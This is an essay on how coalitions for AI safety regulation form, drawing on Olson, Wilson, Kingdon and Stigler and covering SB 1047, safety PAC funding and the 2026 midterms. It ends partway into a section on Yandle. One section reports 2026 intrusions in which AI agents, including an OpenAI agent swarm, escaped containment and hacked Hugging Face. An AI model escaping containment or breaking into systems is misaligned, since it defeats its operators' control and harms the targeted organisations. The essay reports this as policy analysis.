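# How Coalitions for AI Safety Regulation Form and Last

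## Who pays for AI safety rules and who gains

AI safety regulation consists of laws intended to reduce the risk of serious harm from the most capable AI systems. Legislators are concerned about harms such as help with building biological weapons, attacks on computer networks, and systems that act outside their operators' control. The rules apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. There are few such companies, while everyone would benefit from the safety the rules are meant to provide. Political economists have studied this pattern of concentrated costs and diffuse benefits since the 1960s, in fields such as clean air and car safety, and they usually expect the few who bear the costs to win. Supporters of a safety law therefore need a coalition, meaning groups with different aims that act together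 to pass, block or defend a policy.

### What the rules require

AI safety laws and bills often include some of the same four duties. A developer must publish a plan for finding dangerous capabilities and responding to any it finds, test its models, report serious incidents to a public authority, and let outside auditors check its work. Few laws contain all four. California's SB 53 requires plans and incident reports, and the European Union's AI Act also requires testing. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have added yearly audits.

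Safety rules take up a developer's staff time and computing, delay its releases, and put it at risk of a lawsuit if its own documents show that it ignored a warning. Legislators have deliberately limited how many developers the rules cover. *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, a Hyperdimensional newsletter essay written while SB 1047 was pending, notes that the bill covered a new model only if it cost at least $100 million to train.

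### Why large groups stay unorganised

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Olson (1965) argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act together to further it, even when every member of the group is rational, would gain from success and agrees with the others about the goal and the method. Marxists and mainstream students of pressure groups had both assumed that they would. Olson's reason was that success benefits all members, including those who did nothing. A farmer gets the higher price from a tariff whether or not he pays dues to the organisation lobbying for it, and his dues alone will almost certainly not decide whether the tariff passes, so he doesn't pay.

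Free-riding means leaving others to do the work for a benefit one will enjoy anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* presents the reasoning as a dilemma: one person's payment will not make an inadequate supply of the shared good adequate, and if the supply is already adequate, that person can have the good without paying.

Each member's incentive to lobby depends on the size of the group. In *collective action*, a dictionary entry that restates the theory, Olson (2008) begins with two large firms that would gain equally from a tax loophole. Each gets half of whatever its own lobbying wins, which may well be reason enough to lobby alone. With ten identical members the share is a tenth, and with a million it is a millionth. In a small group, each firm also notices what the others do and can bargain with them ("we will pay if you will"). In a group of a million,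 one person's absence does not affect what anyone else decides, so members have no reason to bargain.

Large groups can still organise if they have what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributed. A union has one if it makes membership a condition of employment. Consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed mostly lack such incentives, and Olson pointed out that there is no major country where most consumers belong to an organisation that works mainly for consumers.

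Industries, by contrast, tend to be small groups already. Olson cites a count of 421 trade associations in American metal products, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. He argues that an industry wins on matters peculiar to itself, such as a tariff or a special tax ruling, because it is usually the only organised force involved. Business as a whole has the same troubles as any other large group, and Olson notes that it had failed to stop social-welfare legislation or progressive taxation. For AI, this suggests that developers' position is strongest while safety law remains a technical matter, and weaker once unions and other large organisations take it up.

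### Wilson's four types

If small groups always beat large ones, as Olson's argument taken alone implies, the United States would have few of its environmental and consumer laws. The political scientist James Q. Wilson took up this problem in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a volume of case studies of nine regulatory programmes. According to DeLong's (1982) review of the book, *Models of Regulation*, Wilson thought the theory of regulatory capture (the steering of a rule or regulator towards the interests of the regulated firms) much too simple as a general account. He expected the politics to vary with how costs and benefits are distributed, which gives four types of politics.

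| Costs | Benefits | Wilson's name | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread | Spread | Majoritarian politics | Creation of US Social Security, 1935 |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group politics | Workplace safety rules, with unions against employers |
| Spread | Concentrated | Client politics | US airline regulation from 1938 to the late 1970s |
| Concentrated | Spread | Entrepreneurial politics | US car safety laws of the 1960s |

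Airline regulation is the clearest case. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter of the Princeton teaching materials *The Political Analyst's Toolkit*, describes how the Civil Aeronautics Board kept new airlines out and set fares that guaranteed the existing ones a comfortable profit. Passengers each paid a little of the cost and had no organisation to object on their behalf.

With car safety, the positions were reversed. Carmakers bore the cost, and anyone who might be in a crash gained. The carmakers lost, although on Olson's account they should have won. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, relays Wilson's observation that much of this legislation passed over the objections of well-organised business groups. Wilson called this type entrepreneurial because a person or group, the policy entrepreneur, has to take on the burden of organising support for a policy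 that benefits many others. An earlier version of Wilson's typology, which Gustavsson summarises, describes how such campaigns run. They usually centre on an evil, personified if possible in a company or a victim. Legislators take them up because publicity is valuable to them and costs little. The sponsors also have little reason to compromise, since a bill that accommodates everyone loses the moral appeal that drew support.

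AI safety rules belong in this fourth type, at least at first. The closest earlier case is probably clean air regulation. The political scientist Melnick treats it as a classic example of a large, disorganised population seeking a small benefit for each member, while a relatively small number of companies bear heavy costs.

### Two dollars against twenty million

Suppose a safety rule is worth $2 to each of 100 million people and costs five firms $20 million each. (A rule could be worth $2 to someone by lowering their chance of a $2 million loss by one in a million.) The gains total $200 million and the costs total $100 million, so the rule leaves society $100 million better off.

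Now suppose that writing to a legislator takes $5 worth of effort. Nobody would spend $5 to gain $2, even if the letter were certain to decide the matter. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of tipping the result, it is worth 0.0002 cents to its writer. Each firm, by contrast, would spend up to $20 million on lobbying that was sure to stop the rule. A campaign that only cut the rule's chance of passing from 60 per cent to 30 per cent would still be worth $6 million to each firm.

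The small gain to each person, $2, only partly explains why the public does not fund support for the rule. If all 100 million beneficiaries gave $1, they would raise $100 million, as much as the firms together could rationally spend, and each person would still be $1 ahead. But each person does better by keeping the dollar while the others pay. A larger gain does not remove this incentive. If a letter has a one-in-a-million chance of changing the outcome, writing it is worth only two cents even to someone who believes the rule is worth $20,000 to her personally.

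The five firms can free-ride on one another too, but free-riding hurts them less. If $15 million of lobbying would defeat the rule, any one of them has reason to pay for all of it. If it would take $60 million, none will pay alone, but the five can agree in one meeting to pay $12 million each.

Those who bear a rule's costs can lobby harder than those who benefit, even when the benefits are much larger. The OpenStax textbook section *Special Interest Politics* describes a pollution rule that costs ten companies $8 million each and benefits about 340 million Americans by an average of $10 each. The total benefits are more than forty times the costs, but the section still predicts that the companies will lobby much harder than the public.

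This arithmetic assumes that the letter-writer counts only her own gain. If she counts everyone's gains and losses, including the firms', a one-in-a-million chance of securing a net gain of $100 million is worth $100, far more than her $5 of effort. Olson admitted that altruists might act on this reasoning but thought the possibility usually had no practical importance. That seems too dismissive for AI safety, where many campaigners are motivated by concern for other people, including people not yet born. These campaigners are few, however, and they should expect to do most of the work themselves, because most other people would gain too little personally to justify the effort.

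### How well AI fits the type

The five firms may not bear the whole cost, although the example assumes they do. If they could pass all of it on to 100 million users, each user would pay $1 for a $2 benefit. The costs would then be as diffuse as the gains, and the firms would have little reason to oppose the rule. How much they can pass on depends on competition. They can pass on the cost more easily when a rule applies equally to all of them than when it applies to only some.

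Costs can also reach smaller developers and those who release open models, which gives the large firms allies. The $100 million threshold in SB 1047 applied to new models, but Hyperdimensional points out that the version then pending let a new state agency set the threshold for fine-tuned models, which other developers make by adapting a large model. The agency could have brought start-ups in education or legal services under the law. Open-model developers, who publish a model so that anyone can run and alter it, object that they cannot recall it after release or watch what people do with it. Any duty to control later use therefore burdens them more than a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

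Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that badly designed restrictions on technology concentrate their benefits on incumbents and spread their costs over everyone else, because the largest companies end up shaping the rules meant to constrain them. On that view, AI safety law is really client politics. The argument carries weight for rules that impose high fixed costs on every developer, since large companies can absorb those costs and newcomers cannot. It is much weaker for rules that apply only above $100 million in training costs and so exempt newcomers. It also doesn't fit well with the fact that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047.

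Still, a single firm can gain from a rule that binds its rivals. Suppose one of the five already chooses to spend $15 million of the $20 million on safety. The rule costs it only $5 million more, while each competitor must spend the full $20 million. The firm should support the rule if this difference wins it more than $5 million of extra business. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes a less attractive version, in which the first firms to gain political influence lobby for standards that favour their own technical approach and so shut out later entrants. In either case, the five firms in the example may not act together.

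Some of the gains are also concentrated. Companies that sell audits and model tests would profit from a law that requires them. Hyperdimensional raises a concern about another set of beneficiaries, the organised professions. In its hypothetical case, parents begin to teach their children at home with AI, teachers' unions press the state to respond, and an agency created to prevent catastrophes finds reasons to investigate the models involved. This is conjecture about how an agency might drift over ten or twenty years, and legislators removed the agency in question from SB 1047 before passing it. But it identifies groups that have a stake in AI rules and are organised enough to pursue it. They are possible allies for safety advocates, but they could also push the law beyond its narrow purpose.

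Some objections concern the typology itself. DeLong reports one from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens to the four types when, as is common, nobody knows in advance how the costs and benefits will fall. With AI safety rules, those who bear the costs know more than those who benefit. A developer can estimate the price of an audit, but a person whom a rule saves from a disaster will never find out. The Political Analyst's Toolkit objects that politics determines who pays, so the chapter sorts issues by whether each side has organised. By that test, AI safety rules would move into the interest-group type as soon as their supporters built lasting organisations, even if the costs stayed the same.

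Gustavsson asks what the costs and benefits are measured against, using Swedish income tax as his example. Compared with having no such tax, a marginal rate of 60 per cent on people who earn between 50,000 and 60,000 kronor benefits the majority at the expense of a few. But if the rate for that bracket would otherwise be 65 per cent, those who argue over it see 60 as a gift to a few people at the majority's expense. The choice of baseline also matters for preemption, a federal law's displacement of state laws on the same matter. Compared with no regulation, a weak federal safety law imposes costs on developers. If it also displaces stricter state laws, it relieves developers of costs and becomes client politics. Who gains therefore depends largely on whether Congress would displace every state law or only the weaker ones, which is known as floor preemption and leaves stricter laws in force.

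### Why a popular rule can fail

Opinion polls record which side people take on an issue but provide much less information about its salience, or how much it weighs in their votes and attention. According to Callander, policymakers are free to ignore voters' preferences on an issue if voters are unaware of it, or if it will neither change their votes nor get them involved in some other way.

In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 80,000 favour a safety rule and 20,000 oppose it. Four hundred of the supporters would stop voting for a legislator who voted against the rule, and 2,000 of the opponents would stop voting for one who voted for it. The legislator would therefore lose 1,600 more votes by voting for the rule than by voting against it, even though most voters favour it.

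Gun control in the United States is an imperfect parallel to AI safety regulation. According to The Political Analyst's Toolkit, about 80 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans favour stronger background checks on buyers at gun shows, yet Congress has defeated the proposal several times. The National Rifle Association combines gun manufacturers' money with a large membership that votes on the issue. AI developers have the money but not the membership. Money may be enough, since Callander notes that the cryptocurrency industry, which also has few voters behind it, became the largest political contributor of the 2024 American election cycle. He expects AI firms to gain influence as they grow, and concludes that legislators who wait to learn what the right rules are may by then lack the power to pass them. His argument is theoretical, and he does not measure how quickly legislators would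 lose that power.

Opponents also have the easier task, since they only have to block a change. The Toolkit advises them to respond to a disaster, when attention is high, by calling for more study and letting the public lose interest. But politicians sometimes act for an unorganised public if they think it may become angry before the next election and will know whom to blame.

### Laws, bills and pledges that recur

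- SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of very large models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.
- SB 53, the California law of September 2025 that makes large frontier developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents.
- The RAISE Act, a New York law on similar lines, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025.
- The EU AI Act, the European Union's general AI law of 2024, with special duties for developers of the most capable models.
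- The federal moratorium, a 2025 proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.
- The executive order of December 2025, in which President Donald Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.
- The White House commitments of July 2023, in which seven AI companies promised, among other things, to test their models before release.
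- The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and which included a promise to publish safety frameworks.
- Company safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the firms write for themselves and can rewrite.

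## How a scattered public gets organised

Wilson's policy entrepreneur does the organising that members of a large group will not do for themselves. This does not explain who funds the entrepreneur, or why a cause can fail for ten years and then succeed within a year. Later political scientists worked on both questions, and their answers form a sequence in which an entrepreneur takes up a cause, a patron funds it, an event draws attention to it, and legislators see that supporting it could win them votes. Real campaigns often take these steps out of order or skip one.

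### Patrons, windows and salience

For *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983), Jack Walker surveyed several hundred national associations on how they had started and were funded. Most citizen groups, which people join for a cause rather than because of their occupation, had started with outside money from foundations, rich individuals, government agencies or other associations, and many still depended on it. Such a patron gets round the free-rider problem because one large gift replaces the dues that thousands of beneficiaries would never have paid. In the earlier example, a foundation that gave $5 million would spare campaigners from collecting a dollar each from 100 million people. But a group with a patron can manage without many members, so its existence is poor evidence of how many people support its cause.

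John Kingdon studied the timing of policy change in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in and around the US federal government. He described three mostly independent processes: officials come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and political conditions shift with elections and the national mood. When all three line up, a policy window opens, and for a short time a proposal can get through. The window closes when attention moves on or officials feel they have done something, so entrepreneurs need a proposal ready before it opens. Kingdon also thought a crisis seldom puts a subject on the agenda by itself, and has most effect when it confirms a worry people already had.

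Public attention also affects how much influence business has. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares the politics of corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and argues that expertise and access help firms most when few voters are paying attention. Under those conditions, managers of large companies mostly got the takeover rules they preferred, because legislators deferred to their expertise and left much of the detail to informal committees. Executive pay, which did anger the public, was harder for managers to control, since politicians could win votes by opposing them.

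In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), Gunnar Trumbull disputes the premise that diffuse interests are weak. People tend to suspect that a small group with a lot of money at stake is serving itself, and to trust a claim made on everyone's behalf. Firms therefore look for activists or officials who can vouch that a policy serves the public. Trumbull calls the resulting alliances legitimacy coalitions. If he is right, advocates for a diffuse interest depend heavily on their reputation for speaking for the public, and their opponents will try to destroy that reputation.

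### The car safety law of 1966

In the early 1960s, traffic accidents killed more than 40,000 Americans a year. Carmakers and most officials blamed drivers. Crash researchers had already shown that a car's design affected whether its occupants survived, and had proposed remedies such as seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that collapse on impact. In Kingdon's terms, the proposals were ready, but the deaths were so constant and scattered that few people thought of them as a problem Congress could fix.

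The entrepreneur was Ralph Nader, a young lawyer. His book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, opened with an attack on General Motors' Chevrolet Corvair. He also advised the staff of Senator Abraham Ribicoff, whose subcommittee was holding hearings on car safety. Nader had no membership organisation or foundation behind him, but public money provided some of the support a patron would have given. The Labor Department had paid him as a consultant on car safety, and Congress paid the subcommittee's staff.

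General Motors supplied the event by hiring private detectives to look into Nader's life. When reporters exposed this in March 1966, the company said it had wanted to know whether he was working for people suing over the Corvair, which he was not. The company's president, James Roche, apologised to Nader at a Senate hearing. The campaign now had the evil that Wilson thought such campaigns need, with a named company and a victim the public could picture. The detectives had also looked for a hidden interest that would discredit Nader and found none.

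Some politicians had seen before the scandal that the issue could win votes. President Lyndon Johnson had already proposed a bill, and Senator Warren Magnuson, who had nearly lost his seat in 1962, had taken up consumer protection as a cause to run on. The Senate passed its bill by 76 votes to 0 in June and the House by 371 to 0 in August, though Congress left out criminal penalties, which was a win for carmakers. The largest funding came after the law passed, when General Motors paid Nader $425,000 in 1970 to settle his privacy suit, and he used the money for further consumer campaigns.

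One famous success isn't a representative sample, and other campaigns with a good book and a sympathetic senator have failed. But the case does show that a policy entrepreneur can get a law passed without an organised public if legislators expect the public to notice how they vote.

### Who campaigns for AI safety, and who pays

AI safety has plenty of entrepreneurs and a few large patrons. The funding of Public First Action, an American nonprofit that campaigns for safety standards, transparency and whistleblower protection, is among the best documented. In February 2026 Anthropic gave it $20 million. The company's reason, quoted in Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, resembles Olson's argument: there were "few organized efforts" to mobilise people who understood the stakes, while "vast resources" had gone to the other side. *Anthropic Gives $40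 Million to AI Regulation Group* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a second gift in July brought the total to $40 million. Anthropic's terms bar the group from spending either gift on electing any candidate, although Birnbaum's headline says the money is for candidates.

Public First Action also passes other money to three super PACs (committees that may spend without limit on election advertising), one nonpartisan, one Democratic and one Republican. In April 2026, *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, calculated that at least $5.5 million of this money came from donors other than Anthropic whom the group had not named. Six individuals had given to the PACs directly and so appeared in public filings, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who gave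 $500,000. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). By October, the safety PACs were a major funding force in the midterm elections, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

Most of this fits Walker's account, but the largest known patron, Anthropic, is unusual because it is a company the rules would bind. Critics say Anthropic wants regulation to hold back competitors, while the company says its concern is genuine. Nader never faced this charge because no carmaker was funding him.

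Other groups differ widely in their aims and methods. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies in Washington and has ties to the Public First network. PauseAI organises activists to demand that AI development stop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which spent decades on theory, has turned to public outreach. Humans First is a political advocacy group that tries to connect AI safety to causes with more followers. The Pro-Human AI Coalition lists more than 50 member organisations on four continents, and its co-founders include Frank McCourt of Project Liberty and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute.

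These efforts have not produced a mass membership. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them men and nearly all white. Public First's early advertisements praised Senator Marsha Blackburn for her work on children's safety online and Senator Pete Ricketts for supporting controls on chip exports to China. These choices suggest that its strategists did not expect frontier safety to win many votes by itself.

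### The intrusions of 2026

Between July and September 2026, AI companies disclosed several intrusions by their own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In the best-known case, OpenAI said that a swarm of its agents had escaped containment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that the episode drew attention to the company's safety practices for months.

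On Kingdon's account, this should have been a good window for new policy, because the intrusions confirmed a worry many people already had and existing state laws and bills offered ready proposals. Yet the first federal responses created no binding rules. Six technology executives signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump, promising to work with independent auditors and to keep their tools from hacking systems "in unintended ways". A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, met in October, commissioned a report on AI risk and asked an official, Emil Michael, to set up ways of reporting incidents. Meanwhile, OpenAI's executives stepped up their calls for federal legislation.

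These steps may lead to a law, but they also look like the call for further study that The Political Analyst's Toolkit recommends to opponents of reform. Kingdon's warning also applies, because an agreement and a report let officials feel they have dealt with the problem.

The intrusions weaken one pessimistic argument. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, an essay from about early 2025, Leicht pointed out that many causes gain support as harms mount, as opposition to nuclear power did after the accident at Three Mile Island. He wrote that AI safety might not, because AI could go well until the first serious accident, which might be a catastrophe. In 2026 there were warnings well short of catastrophe. But the Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and its victim was a technology company that most voters had probably never heard of. It aroused much less personal fear than car crashes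 did, or than the data centres that voters were arguing about that autumn.

### How much AI weighed in the November vote

In the national exit polls of November 2026, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Yet Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found after the election that AI had driven only 1 per cent of votes. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that AI came last among the issues on Cygnal's list.

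Most of the gap comes from how the pollsters asked. The exit polls let people rate AI as a major factor alongside other issues. Cygnal's figure concerns what drove the vote, and polls that ask for a single most important issue also give low numbers. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes that 3 per cent of voters told NBC News in October that AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 1 per cent named AI and data centres as the issue that would decide their vote for Congress, and a Gallup ranking that put them tenth of eleven. A voter who cares most about prices and thinks data centres raise her electricity bill would count towards the 56 per cent, but would name the cost of living if asked for her single most important issue.

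Legislators want to know how many people would change their vote over a particular bill, and neither kind of question measures that. One per cent of the 100,000 voters in the earlier example is 1,000 people. That could decide a close race if most of them leaned the same way, but it is an upper limit on the number who vote based on AI issues of any kind, and it includes people who want less regulation.

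Election results might come closer to an answer, but they are hard to interpret. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats with no contrast to draw. Candidates in difficult races may also have been the most likely to campaign on the issue. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which opponents of data centres favoured the local Democratic House candidate by 48 per cent to 25. The association held after adjustment for party, ideology and demographics, but it is still a correlation, and some people may have turned against data centres because Trump was praising them.

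Clearly, more people support regulation than change their vote because of it. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Leicht had described the same gap between support and votes in his earlier essay.

Politicians nonetheless behaved as though votes were at stake. Levy (2026) reports in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* that opposition to data centres had transformed the midterms by late August. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic campaign adviser whom Mills quotes, observed that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the vote approached, though he had not seen their private polling. This is the mechanism Culpepper describes, but it affected decisions about data centres, while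 the details of model testing and incident reports drew as little public attention as takeover law had.

### From data centres to frontier models

Opponents of data centres have organised through local ballot measures, which campaigners for frontier safety have not done. In April 2026 a residents' group in Port Washington, Wisconsin, petitioned for a local vote on requiring voter approval of tax-financing districts worth more than $10 million, which cities use for data centres among other projects. The measure passed with 66 per cent of the vote, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). On 3 November, communities in ten states voted on 41 measures, and the side opposed to development won 40. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped construction. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers*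 (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives. One campaign group claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1.

Safety advocates may read this as a mandate, and some evidence supports them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters' views of data centres tracked their views of AI. In state exit polls cited by the Cato Institute, 58 per cent of voters in Ohio, 56 per cent in Texas and 55 per cent in Mississippi thought that AI would hurt society. Mamo heard voters complain less about any one use of AI than about a world slipping out of their control, a worry close to that of safety researchers. Alex McCoy of Humans First argues that concerns such as jobs, surveillance and data centres can bring people to the larger risks. He may need to start with those concerns,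 since a 2025 poll by Seismic found that extinction risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

People's stated reasons for opposing data centres, however, rarely concern AI itself. In the August survey, 65 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. Asked why in an open question, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its industry. The ballot measures reflect the same priorities. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* explains that the most common approach was a cap on a site's electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts, and that some restrictions lasted only 180 days. None of these measures would prevent a developer from releasing an untested model.

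Data centres also differ from frontier safety in who bears the harm. A resident who expects noise, a strained water supply or a higher power bill has a large personal stake in stopping the project, and she can find others in the same position at a town meeting. That is enough for neighbours to organise without a foundation's support. A safety audit in San Francisco offers her only a tiny reduction in a risk she shares with everybody. Success in Port Washington is therefore weak evidence that the same people would organise for audits.

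These victories probably overstate even the opposition to data centres. Many of the votes took place where residents were already angry enough to gather signatures, and FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio. A statewide poll there found 55 per cent of respondents against construction in their communities, a solid but not overwhelming majority.

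Only a general distrust of AI companies carries over from the data-centre vote. That distrust makes it safer for a legislator to vote for a frontier safety law, but it does not yet make voting against one dangerous. To show that opposing such a law is dangerous, a pollster would have to ask opponents of data centres specifically about audits or incident reports, and then ask whether they would stop supporting a legislator who voted no.

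### Few organisations or many

In *The Flood*, a July 2026 essay, Leicht worries about what will happen when much more money arrives in AI policy. He expects employees of frontier developers to become rich as their companies go public, and many of them to want to spend on AI policy. He thinks they will find only a handful of Washington groups able to take the money, and that having so few organisations and funding channels would be a weakness even with thousands of donors.

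If AI safety advocacy is concentrated in a few connected groups, Leicht argues, opponents can attack all of it at once for a fraction of what the groups spend. Those groups also cannot reach every politician. A candidate on the right may not want to hear from donors with Democratic roots, and a left-wing populist will avoid anyone tied to an AI company. Because nobody yet knows which safety policies are best, committing everything to one agenda risks getting Congress to pass a law that doesn't work. Leicht's main example is a New York congressional primary in which rival AI groups spent heavily for and against Alex Bores, a supporter of safety rules, who lost. He says that such fights have led party leaders to advise members to take no position on AI.

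The attack he predicts soon appeared in print. *The Machine That Decides What You Know*, by Glasspool Malone and Malone, portrays the campaign for regulation as the work of a small network of billionaires, foundations and nonprofits linked by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by quantitative reasoning. Their fear that regulators will end up deciding what chatbots may tell people is speculation. But Transformer, which is sympathetic to the cause, also describes AI safety and effective altruism as deeply entangled, with shared donors. Such an attack can work without refuting any safety proposal, because it challenges the campaign's claim to speak for the public. In Trumbull's account, diffuse interests depend on that claim.

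Leicht also sets out the case for concentrating effort, which is that a single well-funded organisation can pick the decision that matters most and put all its resources into it. Defenders of this approach say that Democrats will drive technology regulation and cannot win office against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion, so safety money should back that alliance. Whether the alliance is worthwhile is a separate dispute. Leicht's own conditions for an effective group strengthen the defenders' case. He says a group needs years of presence in Washington, trusted senior staff and tested messages. All of these are scarce, and ten new organisations would have to compete for them.

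He replies that the returns to spending fall quickly. Once a group has found a message that works and persuaded some politicians to adopt it, further money goes into winning elections, and even $19 million was not enough for Bores to win a primary that few voters were following. That was only one race, though, and his opponent had been the favourite from the start. The spending contest has not escalated quite as he feared, since Leading the Future, the main industry-backed network, reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. But Mother Jones puts Elon Musk's spending on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates at $474 million.

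Leicht is probably right that the movement needs organisations that can talk to different parties, and this seems worth the cost of duplicated staff. But more organisations would not fix the weakness that Glasspool Malone and Malone exploit. If employees of the same few AI companies funded all of them, opponents could still say that the industry was writing its own rules. Money from donors with no stake in an AI company would answer that charge better, and so would publishing the names of the donors behind the $5.5 million.

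## When firms support regulation and when they fight it

In 2026 Anthropic funded a campaign for AI safety rules, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a rival campaign for lighter ones. Such splits help safety advocates, because legislators find it hard to dismiss an objection that every firm in an industry makes. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts, one of whom called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", since governments often defer to it.

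### One rule, two firms

Firms most often disagree about a rule because it costs some of them more than others. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Proving to the US Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can afford it far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 also had high fixed costs, and many smaller banks left the market.

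Suppose an AI safety rule costs firm A $10 million and firm B $40 million, because A already does most of what the rule requires. B has to raise its prices and delay its releases, so some of its customers move to A, which shifts $20 million of profit from B to A.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Both firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of complying | −$10 million | −$40 million | −$50 million |
| Business that moves | +$20 million | −$20 million | 0 |
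| Net result | +$10 million | −$60 million | −$50 million |

A gains $10 million if the rule passes and should support it. But A would take business from B, so B's stake in stopping the rule has grown from $40 million to $60 million. B can still outspend A six to one. A's main value to the coalition is as a witness who can tell legislators that the rule is workable because A already meets most of its requirements. B also can no longer claim to speak for the industry.

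A's support also depends on the law's details. Suppose legislators find a simpler version that protects the public equally well and still costs A $10 million, but costs B only $15 million and moves only $5 million of business from B to A. The two firms together would lose $25 million instead of $50 million, so this is the better law. But A would now lose $5 million and should oppose it.

A firm can also support a rule that wins it no business if it fears a worse one later. Suppose a company sees an even chance that the next serious accident will produce a law costing it $50 million. A modest law today would cost it $10 million but cut that chance to one in ten, so its expected cost would fall from $25 million to $15 million. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, believes some AI companies are reasoning this way. Those companies could be wrong about the odds, since a modest law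 may make a stricter one easier to pass.

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts who gave other explanations for why companies ask for regulation. One thought that some companies genuinely prioritise public safety. Another suspected that large companies want the law to match their existing practice, so that they spend little more while competitors have to catch up. Outsiders can rarely tell these motives apart. Wei and colleagues add that many firms that favour regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

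### What Stigler thought industries wanted

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that firms often seek regulation, which is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Unlike a company, the state can force people to do things, and Stigler listed four ways an industry can profit from that power. It can ask for cash, limits on new competitors, help against substitute products (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine), or legally enforced prices.

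Cash is often the least attractive kind of government help for an industry, because newcomers will arrive to share it. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of half that amount would have been worth as much to the industry, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every new refiner. Stigler therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control who could enter it.

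He tested his approach on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the 48 states, limits were higher where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail journey was long (which made trucks less of a threat), and where the roads were good. These three factors explained half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. For six-wheel trucks they explained only a quarter, and the link with road quality was too weak to distinguish from chance.

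These results fit a weaker claim than Stigler's famous one. Farmers, who were numerous, seem to have influenced the weight limits, as did the railways, and a legislator who cared only about the public would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads. A ProMarket retrospective, published fifty years after Stigler's article, lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers now treat it as the source of the idea. In Peltzman's milder version, a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. That seems the more useful starting point for AI, because it recognizes that a safety law can be worth passing even if it also helps Anthropic or Google.

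### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a US government council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but found that many of them already knew it. He also found that companies did not always oppose the costly rules and were sometimes afraid that he would get rid of them.

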